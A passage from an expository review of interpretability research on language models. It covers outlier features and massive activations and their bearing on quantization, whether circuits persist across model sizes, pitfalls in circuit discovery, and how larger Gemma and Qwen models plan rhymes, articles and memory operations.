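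The number of outliers they counted depended heavily on the definition. None of their 6-billion-parameter or fully trained models had outlier features under the 2022 rule. When they lowered the cut-off from 6 to 4.2, the 410-million-parameter model had one and the fully trained 6-billion-parameter model still had none. Under a relative rule, which counts values more than four standard deviations above the mean, the smaller model had 55 and the larger one 7. The larger model therefore had fewer outliers under both the lower cut-off and the relative rule, the reverse of the trend in Meta's models.

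### Same size, same loss, different outliers

Loss might still be the right axis if models with equal loss always had similar outliers, but they do not. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, used a measure that does not depend on a fixed cut-off. If sⱼ is the root-mean-square value of dimension j across positions in the text, and there are d dimensions, then

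kurtosis = (average of sⱼ⁴) / (average of sⱼ²)²

The kurtosis is 1 when all dimensions are equally large and approaches d when one dominates.

They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 6 billion tokens. One had a standard design, with normalisation layers that rescale the running vector before each component reads it. The other replaced these layers with other means of keeping training stable. The two reached nearly the same loss, but peak kurtosis was above 600 in the standard model and below 10 in the one without normalisation layers. A graph of outliers against loss, like one against size, therefore applies only to models built and trained in a particular way.

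Compression can also fail in very small models. In a standard model with 125 million parameters, it raised perplexity from 16.0 to 63.4 on average, though results varied widely between attempts. With the redesigned network and a different training algorithm, perplexity rose only from 14.71 to 14.87.

### What makes the values grow

The training algorithm matters because of how it treats single dimensions. Adam, the usual choice, gives every parameter its own step size:

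change in parameter = −η m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the parameter's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, η is the learning rate, and ε is a small constant. Dividing by √v enlarges the steps of parameters whose gradients are small. The SOAP algorithm makes the same adjustment along rotated axes, which mix many parameters. When He and colleagues trained a standard small model with SOAP instead of Adam, kurtosis fell from 61 to 5 and perplexity after compression fell from 59 to 16. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) also replaced Adam in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers.

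The effect of one training setting can depend on the others. He et al. found that removing dropout increased kurtosis from 26 to 47, whereas Ahmadian et al. got the best compression without dropout.

Much recent work concerns a related phenomenon called massive activations, even more extreme values that occur at only a few tokens, typically the first one in the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early components add the huge values to the running vector, where they persist until components near the end cancel them by adding the opposite values.

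Massive activations usually occur with attention sinks. The weights of an attention head must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to attend to puts most of its weight on an uninformative token. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) added a gate that can turn down each head's output. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the gate reduced the share of attention on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94. A gate shared by all heads also reduced the activations but left much of the sink in place, so the two can be separated. Sun and colleagues suppressed each separately without making the model worse at predicting text.

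Not every change to the architecture prevents massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answer, but massive activations formed again inside it.

Weight decay limits how large the values become. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, found that the peak was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of the decay. If this also held for Ahmadian and colleagues' models, raising weight decay from 0.001 to 0.1 would make the peak ten times smaller. But the relationship was found in much smaller models, including one with 51 million parameters. McClendon and colleagues also compared three runs of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and found that no two runs shared any of the three dimensions with the largest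 values, so which dimensions carry these values depends on chance.

Size still has an effect within most model families. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, found that the largest activation in Qwen2.5 models rose from 7,968 at 1.5 billion parameters to 13,248 at 7 billion and 30,848 at 32 billion. Differences between families were far greater, with a maximum of 696,320 in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and 132 in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. These finished models differ in many ways, so comparing them does not identify a cause.

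Models can also differ in how they use their outliers. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied dimensions with extreme values in the last layer. In several models, these dimensions raise the scores of common words such as "the". Removing 36 of them from a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model reduced its accuracy in predicting the next token from 43.0 to 34.3 per cent. Removing all four of OPT-13B's outlier dimensions reduced its accuracy only from 42.7 to 42.5 per cent.

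### Choosing the axis in advance

Dettmers and colleagues chose perplexity as an axis when they already had results for the large models. Their table allows a rough test of whether it would have given a warning. An exponential curve fitted to the seven models with up to 2.7 billion parameters gives these predictions for the other three:

| Model | Layers affected: predicted | Layers affected: measured | Outlier features: predicted | Outlier features: measured |
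|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 56% | 62% | 4.6 | 6 |
| Meta, 6.7 billion | 58% | 100% | 4.8 | 6 |
| Meta, 13 billion | 60% | 100% | 5.1 | 7 |

The curve comes close for GPT-J but completely misses the spread to all layers. It predicts the number of outlier features better, though all three predictions are too low. A forecaster would have had to pick the right measure as well as the right axis, and the number of outlier features alone does not show when compression will fail.

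The forecaster would also have needed a definition of an outlier. Dettmers and colleagues chose a magnitude of 6 because treating all larger values separately was enough to prevent the damage from compression, and they could only learn this by compressing models that it damaged. A forecast based on these models would have failed for models trained differently, such as Ahmadian and colleagues' 52-billion-parameter model, which has no outlier features by the same definition.

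## Do large models keep the mechanisms found in small ones?

Most known circuits come from models far smaller than the ones people use, so it matters whether larger models do the same tasks in the same way. On at least one well-studied task, a model with 2.8 billion parameters appears to follow much the same steps as one with 160 million, though with more attention heads. Such comparisons are difficult because two circuit diagrams can differ even when the mechanism is the same, and a single diagram can combine two mechanisms.

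### Four tasks across the Pythia models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They also tested the behaviour of the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, but searching those for circuits would have cost too much. They used four tasks:

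| Task | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | "When Mary and John left, John gave the keys to" | "Mary", not "John" |
| Pronoun | "Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he", not "she" |
| Later year | "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" | Any ending above 32 |
| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are", not "is" |

To find a circuit, they did the following:

1. They paired each prompt with a corrupted version that calls for a different answer. In the recipient task, for example, Mary gives the keys instead of John.
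2. For every connection between components, they used gradients to estimate how much the result would change if that connection carried its value from the corrupted prompt.
3. They ranked the connections by this estimate and looked for the smallest set that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance when all other connections carried corrupted values.

By the end of training, all the models except the smallest performed about equally well on each task. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the recipient task, and its verb agreement got worse late in training. Above a certain size, larger models did not learn faster. On the recipient task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the two largest learned about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model.

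This looks more orderly than Baherwani and colleagues' results on the recipient task, where many runs failed. But Baherwani and colleagues required the right answer to a single prompt, while Tigges and colleagues averaged the model's preference for the right name over 70 prompts.

The relevant attention heads also appeared at similar points in training. Induction heads formed in most models soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy a name to the output, formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or while the models improved on the recipient task.

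Individual heads did not keep their roles, but performance remained stable throughout. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which predicted the next item in a series, stopped doing so near the end of training, just as a third head started.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues examined the recipient task more closely. The finished 160-million-parameter model solves it in three steps:

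1. Induction heads detect that one name has occurred twice.
2. A second group of heads uses this information to steer later heads away from the repeated name.
3. Name-mover heads copy the other name to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

For each step, the researchers measured the effect of the heads they had identified as a share of the effect of all heads that could act at that point. These shares stayed stable through training at every size from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, whereas a switch to another algorithm should have lowered them. They were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step. Unlike the smallest model, the larger ones also used heads that attend to an earlier copy of the same word. So the change was mostly in where the models carried out the steps, and these extra heads were a small addition.

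This is good evidence for continuity on one task, although with shares of 50 to 70 per cent, other heads could still be doing something different. Tigges and colleagues did not run the same test on the other three tasks. They also chose tasks that small models can learn, and they think harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions, may well show different trends.

Circuits generally had more components in larger models. The correlation between model size and average circuit size was 0.9 for the later-year task, 0.72 for the recipient and agreement tasks, and 0.6 for the pronoun task. The 0.6 correlation could easily be due to chance, since there are only six Pythia sizes in this range. Tigges and colleagues suggest that larger models spread the same role over more heads. Circuit size fluctuated during training without a clear pattern.

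### A circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same kind of analysis on Chinchilla, which is 25 times larger than the largest model in which Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits. Lieberum's team studied how Chinchilla answers MMLU's multiple-choice questions, particularly how it gets from the right answer to the letter that labels it.

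Smaller versions of Chinchilla could not do this. The table shows accuracy when the models chose a letter, and when Lieberum and colleagues instead compared the probabilities that the models gave to the full text of each option:

| Parameters | Choosing a letter | Comparing answer texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model therefore had some knowledge that it could not express as a letter. Even when the question was only which option matched a given word fragment, the two smaller models could not pick the right letter. They recognised the format but spread their probability evenly over the four letters. Lieberum and colleagues suspect this is because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard for a network.

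Lieberum and colleagues could calculate each component's direct contribution to the score of the right letter because the components' outputs are added together. Of the 5,200 attention heads and MLP layers, 45 accounted for 80 per cent of the positive contributions. When they copied in the activations of these 45 from a prompt with a different right answer, the model gave that prompt's answer with most of its usual accuracy.

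In Chinchilla's main route, some heads first move information from the text of the right option to the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads then use that information to attend to the option's label and raise the score of that letter. Someone who extrapolated from the induction circuit in small models would have been right to expect attention heads that copy tokens, but could have wrongly guessed that the model copies each label into the text of its option and then attends to the text.

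The standard methods worked at this scale, but they did not fully explain the components. The correct letter heads work by matching signals, which Lieberum and colleagues could reduce to three dimensions without harming performance. They guessed that these dimensions encode an option's place in the list, such as "second item". If so, the same three dimensions should work with any labels. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the reduced signals recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads seem to use both general information about list position and something specific to the usual four letters.

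Some results remained unexplained. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when Lieberum and colleagues patched them. Other heads always attended to the same letter, so they could not produce a general solution on their own. The study shows that researchers can find circuits in a large model, but the smaller versions could not do the task, so it does not show that the large model kept a small model's circuit.

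### Different diagrams for the same mechanism

Circuits found in models of two sizes may look different because of the search method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model has to produce the sixth.

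They varied only how common the words were in the training text, using four frequency bands and a mixture. For each condition, they sampled new words three times and searched for a circuit each time, which gave 75 circuits. The search removes connections one by one, as long as each removal changes the output by less than a fixed amount.

The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, the average overlap was only 38.5 per cent for circuits from the same frequency band and 36.6 per cent for circuits from different bands. The choice of band had a small but statistically reliable effect on the circuit found, much smaller than the effect of repeating the search.

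Tests of function told a different story from the diagrams:

- Connections found for only one band helped on all bands. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the core shared by all five conditions, accuracy on other bands rose by 81 to 97 per cent as much as accuracy on the original band.
- In every model except the smallest, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the accuracy that the shared core lacked.
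- When they moved an internal state from a prompt with rare words to one with common words, or the reverse, the output followed the inserted state at least 94 per cent of the time. This again excludes the smallest model, which was poor at the task.

The share of a circuit's connections that appeared in all five conditions fell from 74 per cent in the smallest model to 27 per cent in the largest. Functional tests found no reliable sign that larger models develop specialised circuits for common and rare words, though comparing the circuit diagrams alone could easily suggest it. A more likely explanation for the drop is that larger models have more interchangeable routes, and small differences in the data determine which of them the search keeps.

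To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

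Bayat Makou and colleagues also warn against pooling results from models of different sizes, and name Tigges and colleagues' study as one at risk. In their own data, two properties of circuits had a correlation of 0.96 when all five models were pooled, but an average correlation of only 0.01 within single models. Tigges and colleagues were asking about size itself, so they had to compare models. Still, larger Pythia models usually have more heads, which could by itself make their circuits larger. One exception is the 1-billion-parameter model, which has 128 heads, while the 410-million-parameter model has 384.

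### Several mechanisms for the same task

The opposite error is to take one circuit as evidence of one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They scored each circuit from 0, for no better than a fully corrupted model, to 1, for as good as the whole model:

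| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit worked on both tasks, but it was mostly a combination of the other two circuits, with only 2 per cent of its connections appearing in neither. A circuit can therefore reproduce a model's behaviour very well and still contain two mechanisms.

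The same problem can arise within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the recipient task or replacing the names with letters. They tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another, in GPT-2 small and in Qwen and Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Task | Pairs of versions | Work in both directions | Work in one direction | Work in neither |
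|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

When only one direction works, one mechanism may include the other, or two mechanisms may partly overlap. The seven pairs that work in neither direction are the clearest sign of different mechanisms. On repeated sequences, every circuit worked on every version, which fits Bayat Makou and colleagues' finding of a single copying mechanism. But results on the recipient task, which provides the best evidence for continuity across sizes, were much less uniform. Two studies using different versions of the task could find different circuits even in the same model.

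Circuit overlap poorly predicted which pairs would work. Median overlap was 54 per cent for pairs that worked in both directions, 55 per cent for those that worked in one, and 45 per cent for those that worked in neither.

Difficulty may also affect which method a model uses. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, gave Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, addition problems with every combination of one- to eight-digit numbers. They patched each attention head in turn and compared which heads mattered most. The results fell into three groups:

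- If both numbers had the same length, many of the important heads were in layers 14 to 17.
- If one number had a single digit, the important heads were mainly in early and late layers.
- For the remaining problems, they were spread throughout the model and included many heads from the other two groups.

Sun and colleagues interpret these groups as different algorithms with sharp transitions between them. Their evidence does not establish this, because they defined a change of algorithm as a change in which heads matter. They did not test whether a circuit for one group works on another, and they did not patch the MLP layers, which might do part of the arithmetic. The three patterns could still belong to one mechanism by Bayat Makou and colleagues' standard.

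If models do switch methods, comparisons across sizes need care. Suppose a small and a large model can both add by recalling answers or by following a procedure, but the large one uses recall for longer numbers than the small one does. On four-digit sums, the large model might use recall while the small one follows the procedure, so they would appear to have different mechanisms even though each has both.

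### Factual recall in different model families

Differences between developers' models can also look like effects of size. Early studies of GPT models found that recalling facts about a subject, such as the city where a landmark stands, depends mainly on early MLP layers. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test on 17 models. They added noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model could no longer recall the fact, then restored one component's original activation and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

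In most GPT and Llama models, early MLP layers mattered most. In Qwen models, early attention layers also had large effects. GPT-2 XL and a Qwen model differ in this way even though both have 1.5 billion parameters, so size cannot be the reason. Models that DeepSeek made by further training Qwen or Llama mostly resembled the originals. Choe and colleagues do not know which feature of the Qwen models causes the difference.

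The result also depends on the type of intervention. In the Qwen model, Choe and colleagues restored the subject's activations but kept one attention layer corrupted, the one where the effects were most concentrated. This reduced recovery by only 8 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the corresponding MLP layer, which on its own would suggest that attention hardly mattered. But when they switched off five neighbouring attention layers at once, recall dropped substantially. They suggest that information can get around a single blocked attention layer.

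Mechanisms sometimes differed within a family too. Early attention layers contributed in GPT-2 Large but not clearly in the two smaller GPT-2 models. In the switching-off test, recall depended on early attention in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and on early MLP layers in an 8-billion-parameter one. Size could explain these differences, but the two Llama models also come from different releases, and each represents only one training run.

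### How to tell whether two sizes share an algorithm

Within one model, researchers can test whether two circuits are interchangeable by using each on the other's prompts. They cannot do this between models of different sizes, because the connections do not correspond. They can instead compare the intermediate results that each model calculates. Different findings support different conclusions:

| What researchers find in both models | What it supports |
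|---|---|
| Heads with the same attention pattern | Both models contain such heads, but the task may not depend on them |
| Damage to the task when they ablate those heads | Both models use the heads, perhaps for different steps |
| The same change in the answer when they replace one intermediate result | Both models calculate that result and use it in the same way |
| The same for every step, with little performance left unexplained | Both models use the same algorithm on these prompts |

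The recipient task shows why the third row is stronger than the second. After "When Mary and John left, John gave the keys to", the model must avoid the repeated name. The signal that steers it away from John could mean "avoid the second name" or "avoid John". To distinguish these, researchers can run the model on "When Anna and Tom left, Anna gave the keys to" and copy the steering signal from that run into the first prompt. If the signal encodes position, it means "avoid the first name", and the answer should change from Mary to John. If it encodes the name, it means "avoid Anna", which gives the model no reason to prefer Mary or John.

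A small and a large model could produce different results on this test even if their heads had identical attention patterns and ablating those heads did equal damage in both. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that the same name-mover head can carry different signals when the wording of the prompt changes.

The comparison also needs controls. Both models should solve the same prompts, including some where rival algorithms give different answers. For example, if the recipient's name always came first, a model that copied the first name would answer correctly. Researchers should repeat the search several times and use several training seeds at each size. They should also check that their method can detect two mechanisms where they know two exist.

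Tigges and colleagues' work on the recipient task meets part of this standard. They traced the effect of each step on the next and measured how much the known heads explained, but they did not compare several seeds. Their evidence on when each type of head appears belongs mostly in the first row of the table. Researchers cannot make the comparison for choosing answer letters in Chinchilla, because the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models have no working mechanism for that task.

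## Where do larger models take a different internal route?

On the recipient task, larger Pythia models kept the steps that smaller ones used, but in Google's Gemma 3 the route for rhyming changes with size. When writing the second line of a couplet, the 27-billion-parameter version takes the rhyme largely from the line break, whereas the 12-billion-parameter version takes it from the last word of the first line. Other studies from 2026 report that size also changes how models choose between "a" and "an", manage a memory of past conversations, and recall facts. The evidence for these changes is weaker, and some may not involve a new route.

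### Where Gemma 3 keeps the rhyme

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had 14 models from three families finish rhyming couplets. One first line was "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and a good second line might end in "night". To produce the rhyme, a model has to get information about "fright" to the end of the second line. Later positions can attend directly to "fright". Alternatively, attention heads can first copy the rhyme to the line break, and later positions can read it there. The finished poem may be the same either way, so Ma and Rui used activation patching to tell the routes apart:

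1. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear".
2. They ran a model on the "fear" prompt and saved its vectors at the line break.
3. They ran it on the "fright" prompt, but put the saved vectors in place of its own at the line break. The vectors at "fright" stayed as they were.
4. They had the model finish the couplet 20 times and counted how often the ending rhymed with "fear".
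5. They repeated this with the vectors at the last word instead of those at the line break.

With five pairs of prompts, each test produced 100 completions. When Ma and Rui replaced the vectors in all layers at once, the share of completions with the new rhyme was:

| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 78% | 0% |
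| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

The two figures for the 27-billion-parameter model add up to more than 100 per cent because replacing the last word also changes what later layers copy to the line break. The Qwen3 figures at the line break were 7, 2, 7, 2, 7 and 1 per cent from the smallest model to the largest, so they show no trend with size.

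Replacing vectors one layer at a time showed where the rhyme information moves. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, which has 62 layers, replacing the last word's vector worked well in early layers but largely stopped working around layer 30. Replacing the line break's vector began to work at about the same depth and peaked at 63 per cent at layer 33. Ma and Rui found no such crossover in the largest Qwen3 and Llama models, where the last word mattered throughout. They leave open whether Gemma uses the line break's vector in ordinary writing or only responds to it when someone inserts a different rhyme there. The results suggest ordinary use, since Gemma no longer seems to depend on the last word's vector by layer 30.

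Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 do most of the copying. Ma and Rui ranked heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word. Three of the five put at least 95 per cent of their attention on that word. They then let the new rhyme reach the line break only through the top-ranked heads. With five heads, 57 per cent of completions took the new rhyme, which is 90 per cent of the best result from replacing the whole vector in a single layer. MLP layers and randomly chosen heads had no effect. The ranking itself does not inflate the result, because it used attention and not the heads' effect on the rhyme.

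In a simpler version of the test, replacing the outputs of one, two or three of these heads did almost nothing, while replacing five changed 46 per cent of rhymes. The old and new rhymes probably compete, and the model uses the new one only when enough heads carry it. If the heads had developed one after another as models grew, a researcher who looked only at the poems might have missed the first few.

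Linear probes showed a more gradual change with scale. Ma and Rui trained them to predict the rhyming word from a model's vectors, using 1,000 couplets for training and 200 for testing. They compared accuracy at the line break with accuracy at the next position, the first word of the new line. In Gemma 3, accuracy was 0.11 higher at the line break in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.38 higher in the 27-billion-parameter model. The 12-billion-parameter model therefore has information about the rhyme at the line break but does not seem to use it. The largest Qwen3 and Llama models also had clearly higher accuracy at the line break, although replacing the vectors there changed almost nothing. Attention heads at the line break may copy information about the sound of the first line's last word without any later component using that information.

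The main weakness is the small number of prompts. At layer 33, the success rate ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across the five pairs, and allowing for this variation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48 to 78 per cent, still well above zero. Ma and Rui also checked the three largest models with a different intervention on ten rhyme sounds and found the same pattern, with success rates of 85 to 95 per cent at Gemma's line break between layers 30 and 40. But they studied only one task, and they had no model between 12 and 27 billion parameters, so the new route could appear suddenly or gradually in that range.

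### A smaller model with the same route

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts the 2025 finding that started interest in the line break. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku more often ended with another rhyme, such as "habit", and changed the words leading up to it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". Anthropic has not published Haiku's size, so we can't tell from this finding at what scale this starts. The researchers also did not examine the last word of the first line, so Haiku may use both positions.

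Maar and colleagues looked for the same thing in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they calculated

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activation for lines rhyming with "pain" − average activation for lines rhyming with "sick")

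and added it at one position in one layer. They averaged over 85 lines for each rhyme sound and tested the vector on 20 others.

Steering at the last word worked in every model. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and the 9-billion-parameter version of its predecessor, Gemma 2. The 9-billion-parameter model therefore has a route that the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 lacks, and that is also missing from the far larger Qwen3 and Llama models that Ma and Rui tested. Any size threshold applies within one family at most. The effect appeared in both the base and the instruction-tuned versions of the two Gemma models, so the route probably formed in pretraining.

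Another of their experiments shows that the 27-billion-parameter model still has the old route, so the line-break route is an addition rather than a replacement, in the terms used earlier for circuits. Maar and colleagues prevented later positions from attending to the last word, the line break, or both. The model rhymed poorly when both were blocked, but still rhymed well when either one alone was blocked. Ma and Rui describe a "handoff" from the last word to the line break, which is accurate for the order of events when both positions are available, but the last word is enough when the line break is blocked.

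The two routes may share components. In Gemma 2, two attention heads in layers 30 and 31 read the rhyme by attending to both the last word and the line break. Maar and colleagues copied the outputs of these heads from a steered run into an unsteered one. In four couplets, this recovered 59 to 93 per cent of steering's effect on the next word. The new part of the mechanism could therefore be quite small, with earlier heads putting a second copy of the rhyme where these two heads can read it.

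Gemma 2 also has a feature that responds to words rhyming with "night". It tends to be active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, when the rhyme is already complete. A similar feature in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model responds to the words but not to the line break, which is consistent with the failure of steering in that model.

It is not clear how the extra copy helps. Gemma 3 did best on one measure when both positions were available, but Maar and colleagues leave open whether the line-break route explains why these models plan better. The route could help a model prepare a particular word as well as a sound. When they steered the models towards "night" or "light", the frequency of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 and 50 in Gemma 3. They tested only one prompt, so this is weak evidence that larger models form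 more specific plans.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

A plan for a later word can also affect the word just before it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied this in Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that both causes it to produce that word (forward planning) and shapes the words leading up to it (backward planning).

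In the main task, a model continues "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", and the model can only choose "an" reliably if it already has some idea of the next word. The dataset has 458 such descriptions, 105 of which need "an". All the models did well when the answer was "a", which is much more common in English. The two smallest models always chose "a". Above that size, performance on "an" improved smoothly with scale, but only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right.

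Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to look inside the models. A transcoder is an extra network that imitates one MLP layer but builds its output from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, then trace how it affects other features and the output. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is" and activated other features that raise the score of "an".

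Hanna and Ameisen tested these planning features by setting them to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplying them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. When "an" was correct, zeroing the features lowered its probability and boosting them raised it sharply. Neither change made much difference when "a" was correct. Boosting random features did not help.

The intervention also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often fail the task. These models therefore have a working connection from the planned word to the article, but their planning features don't activate reliably. Far fewer are active when these models wrongly choose "a" than when they correctly choose "an". In the 14-billion-parameter model, many are active in both cases. The two smallest models seldom have any. So the route seems to strengthen between 4 and 14 billion parameters, and a new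 route may appear somewhere between 1.7 and 4 billion.

Most of the influence of the "accountant" feature on "an" passes through intermediate features. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating the interventions while freezing all other features. This left only the direct effect, where boosting "accountant" could boost "an" simply because its vector resembles the output vector for "an". The results were much weaker.

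The size at which a model succeeds depends on the task. In another test, the model continues "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The right continuation is "is 1", so the verb depends on a number the model has not yet written. Models with 8 billion parameters or more always chose "is" correctly, while smaller ones usually chose "are". The smaller models could do the subtraction, because they went on to give the right number, as in "there are 1 dog", but they did not use the result early enough to choose the verb. On a Spanish version with "el" and "la", no model got more than 60 per cent of the "la" cases right, and the models had few planning features to boost.

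Maar and colleagues found signs of planning in much smaller models. They steered models at the end of a question towards a different answer, for example from "elephant" to "whale". Steering shifted the share of "an" and "a" in the expected direction in all 23 models, even at 1 billion parameters. Both results can be true because Hanna and Ameisen counted how often the correct article was the model's first choice, while Maar and colleagues measured changes in how often models used each article. A weak influence could shift the frequencies without often making "an" the first choice. Maar and colleagues' prompts also contained worked examples with both articles, which may have made "an" easier to produce.

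### Weaker planning in Qwen3's couplets

Hanna and Ameisen also tested Qwen3 on couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. In the larger models, they found a circuit that begins most of its computation near the end of the second line. Features that detect the approaching end of the line cause the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve its rhyme. This agrees with Ma and Rui's finding that Qwen3 does not depend on a copy of the rhyme at the line break.

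Hanna and Ameisen tested for forward planning by suppressing the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosting those from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then used the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. They tested for backward planning by removing the last word from both the second line written under steering and the original second line, then steering the model towards the new rhyme from each. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often from it, but it did so about equally often from either line.

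Maar and colleagues got a more positive result with a different test. They removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model supply a new last word. All models chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the wording of the rest of the line must have made that rhyme more likely. This test may be better at detecting small effects, because only the wording can lead the model to the rhyme. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the steering also pushes the model towards the rhyme, which could hide a small effect of the wording.

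The larger Qwen3 models showed some planning over short distances. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" was active a few words early. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while models continued simple stories, larger models more often wrote a whole fitting phrase, such as "in the night". Few outputs met all the researchers' conditions, and the result depended on how strongly they boosted the features. In Qwen3, size seems to extend planning from the next word to a short phrase, but seldom to a whole line.

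### Memory circuits in Qwen3 agents

An AI agent that remembers earlier conversations may call its language model three times to handle one piece of information. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls these steps Write, Manage and Read. In Write, the model extracts a fact from a conversation. In Manage, it decides whether to add the fact, update or delete an old one, or change nothing. In Read, it answers a question from the stored facts. In one example, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model replaced a stored fact about a car with an unrelated preference for hiking, while an 8-billion-parameter model kept the fact about the car.

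Mao and colleagues used transcoders to find the ten most important features for each step. They removed these features and measured how much the probability of the model's chosen next token changed. They then subtracted the change from removing random features in the same layers. The difference, which they call the causal gap, was:

| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
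| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

At 0.6 billion parameters, only Manage has a gap clearly above zero. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can route information before they can reliably extract or use it. The same order appears in two sizes of Gemma 3, so it is probably not specific to Qwen3.

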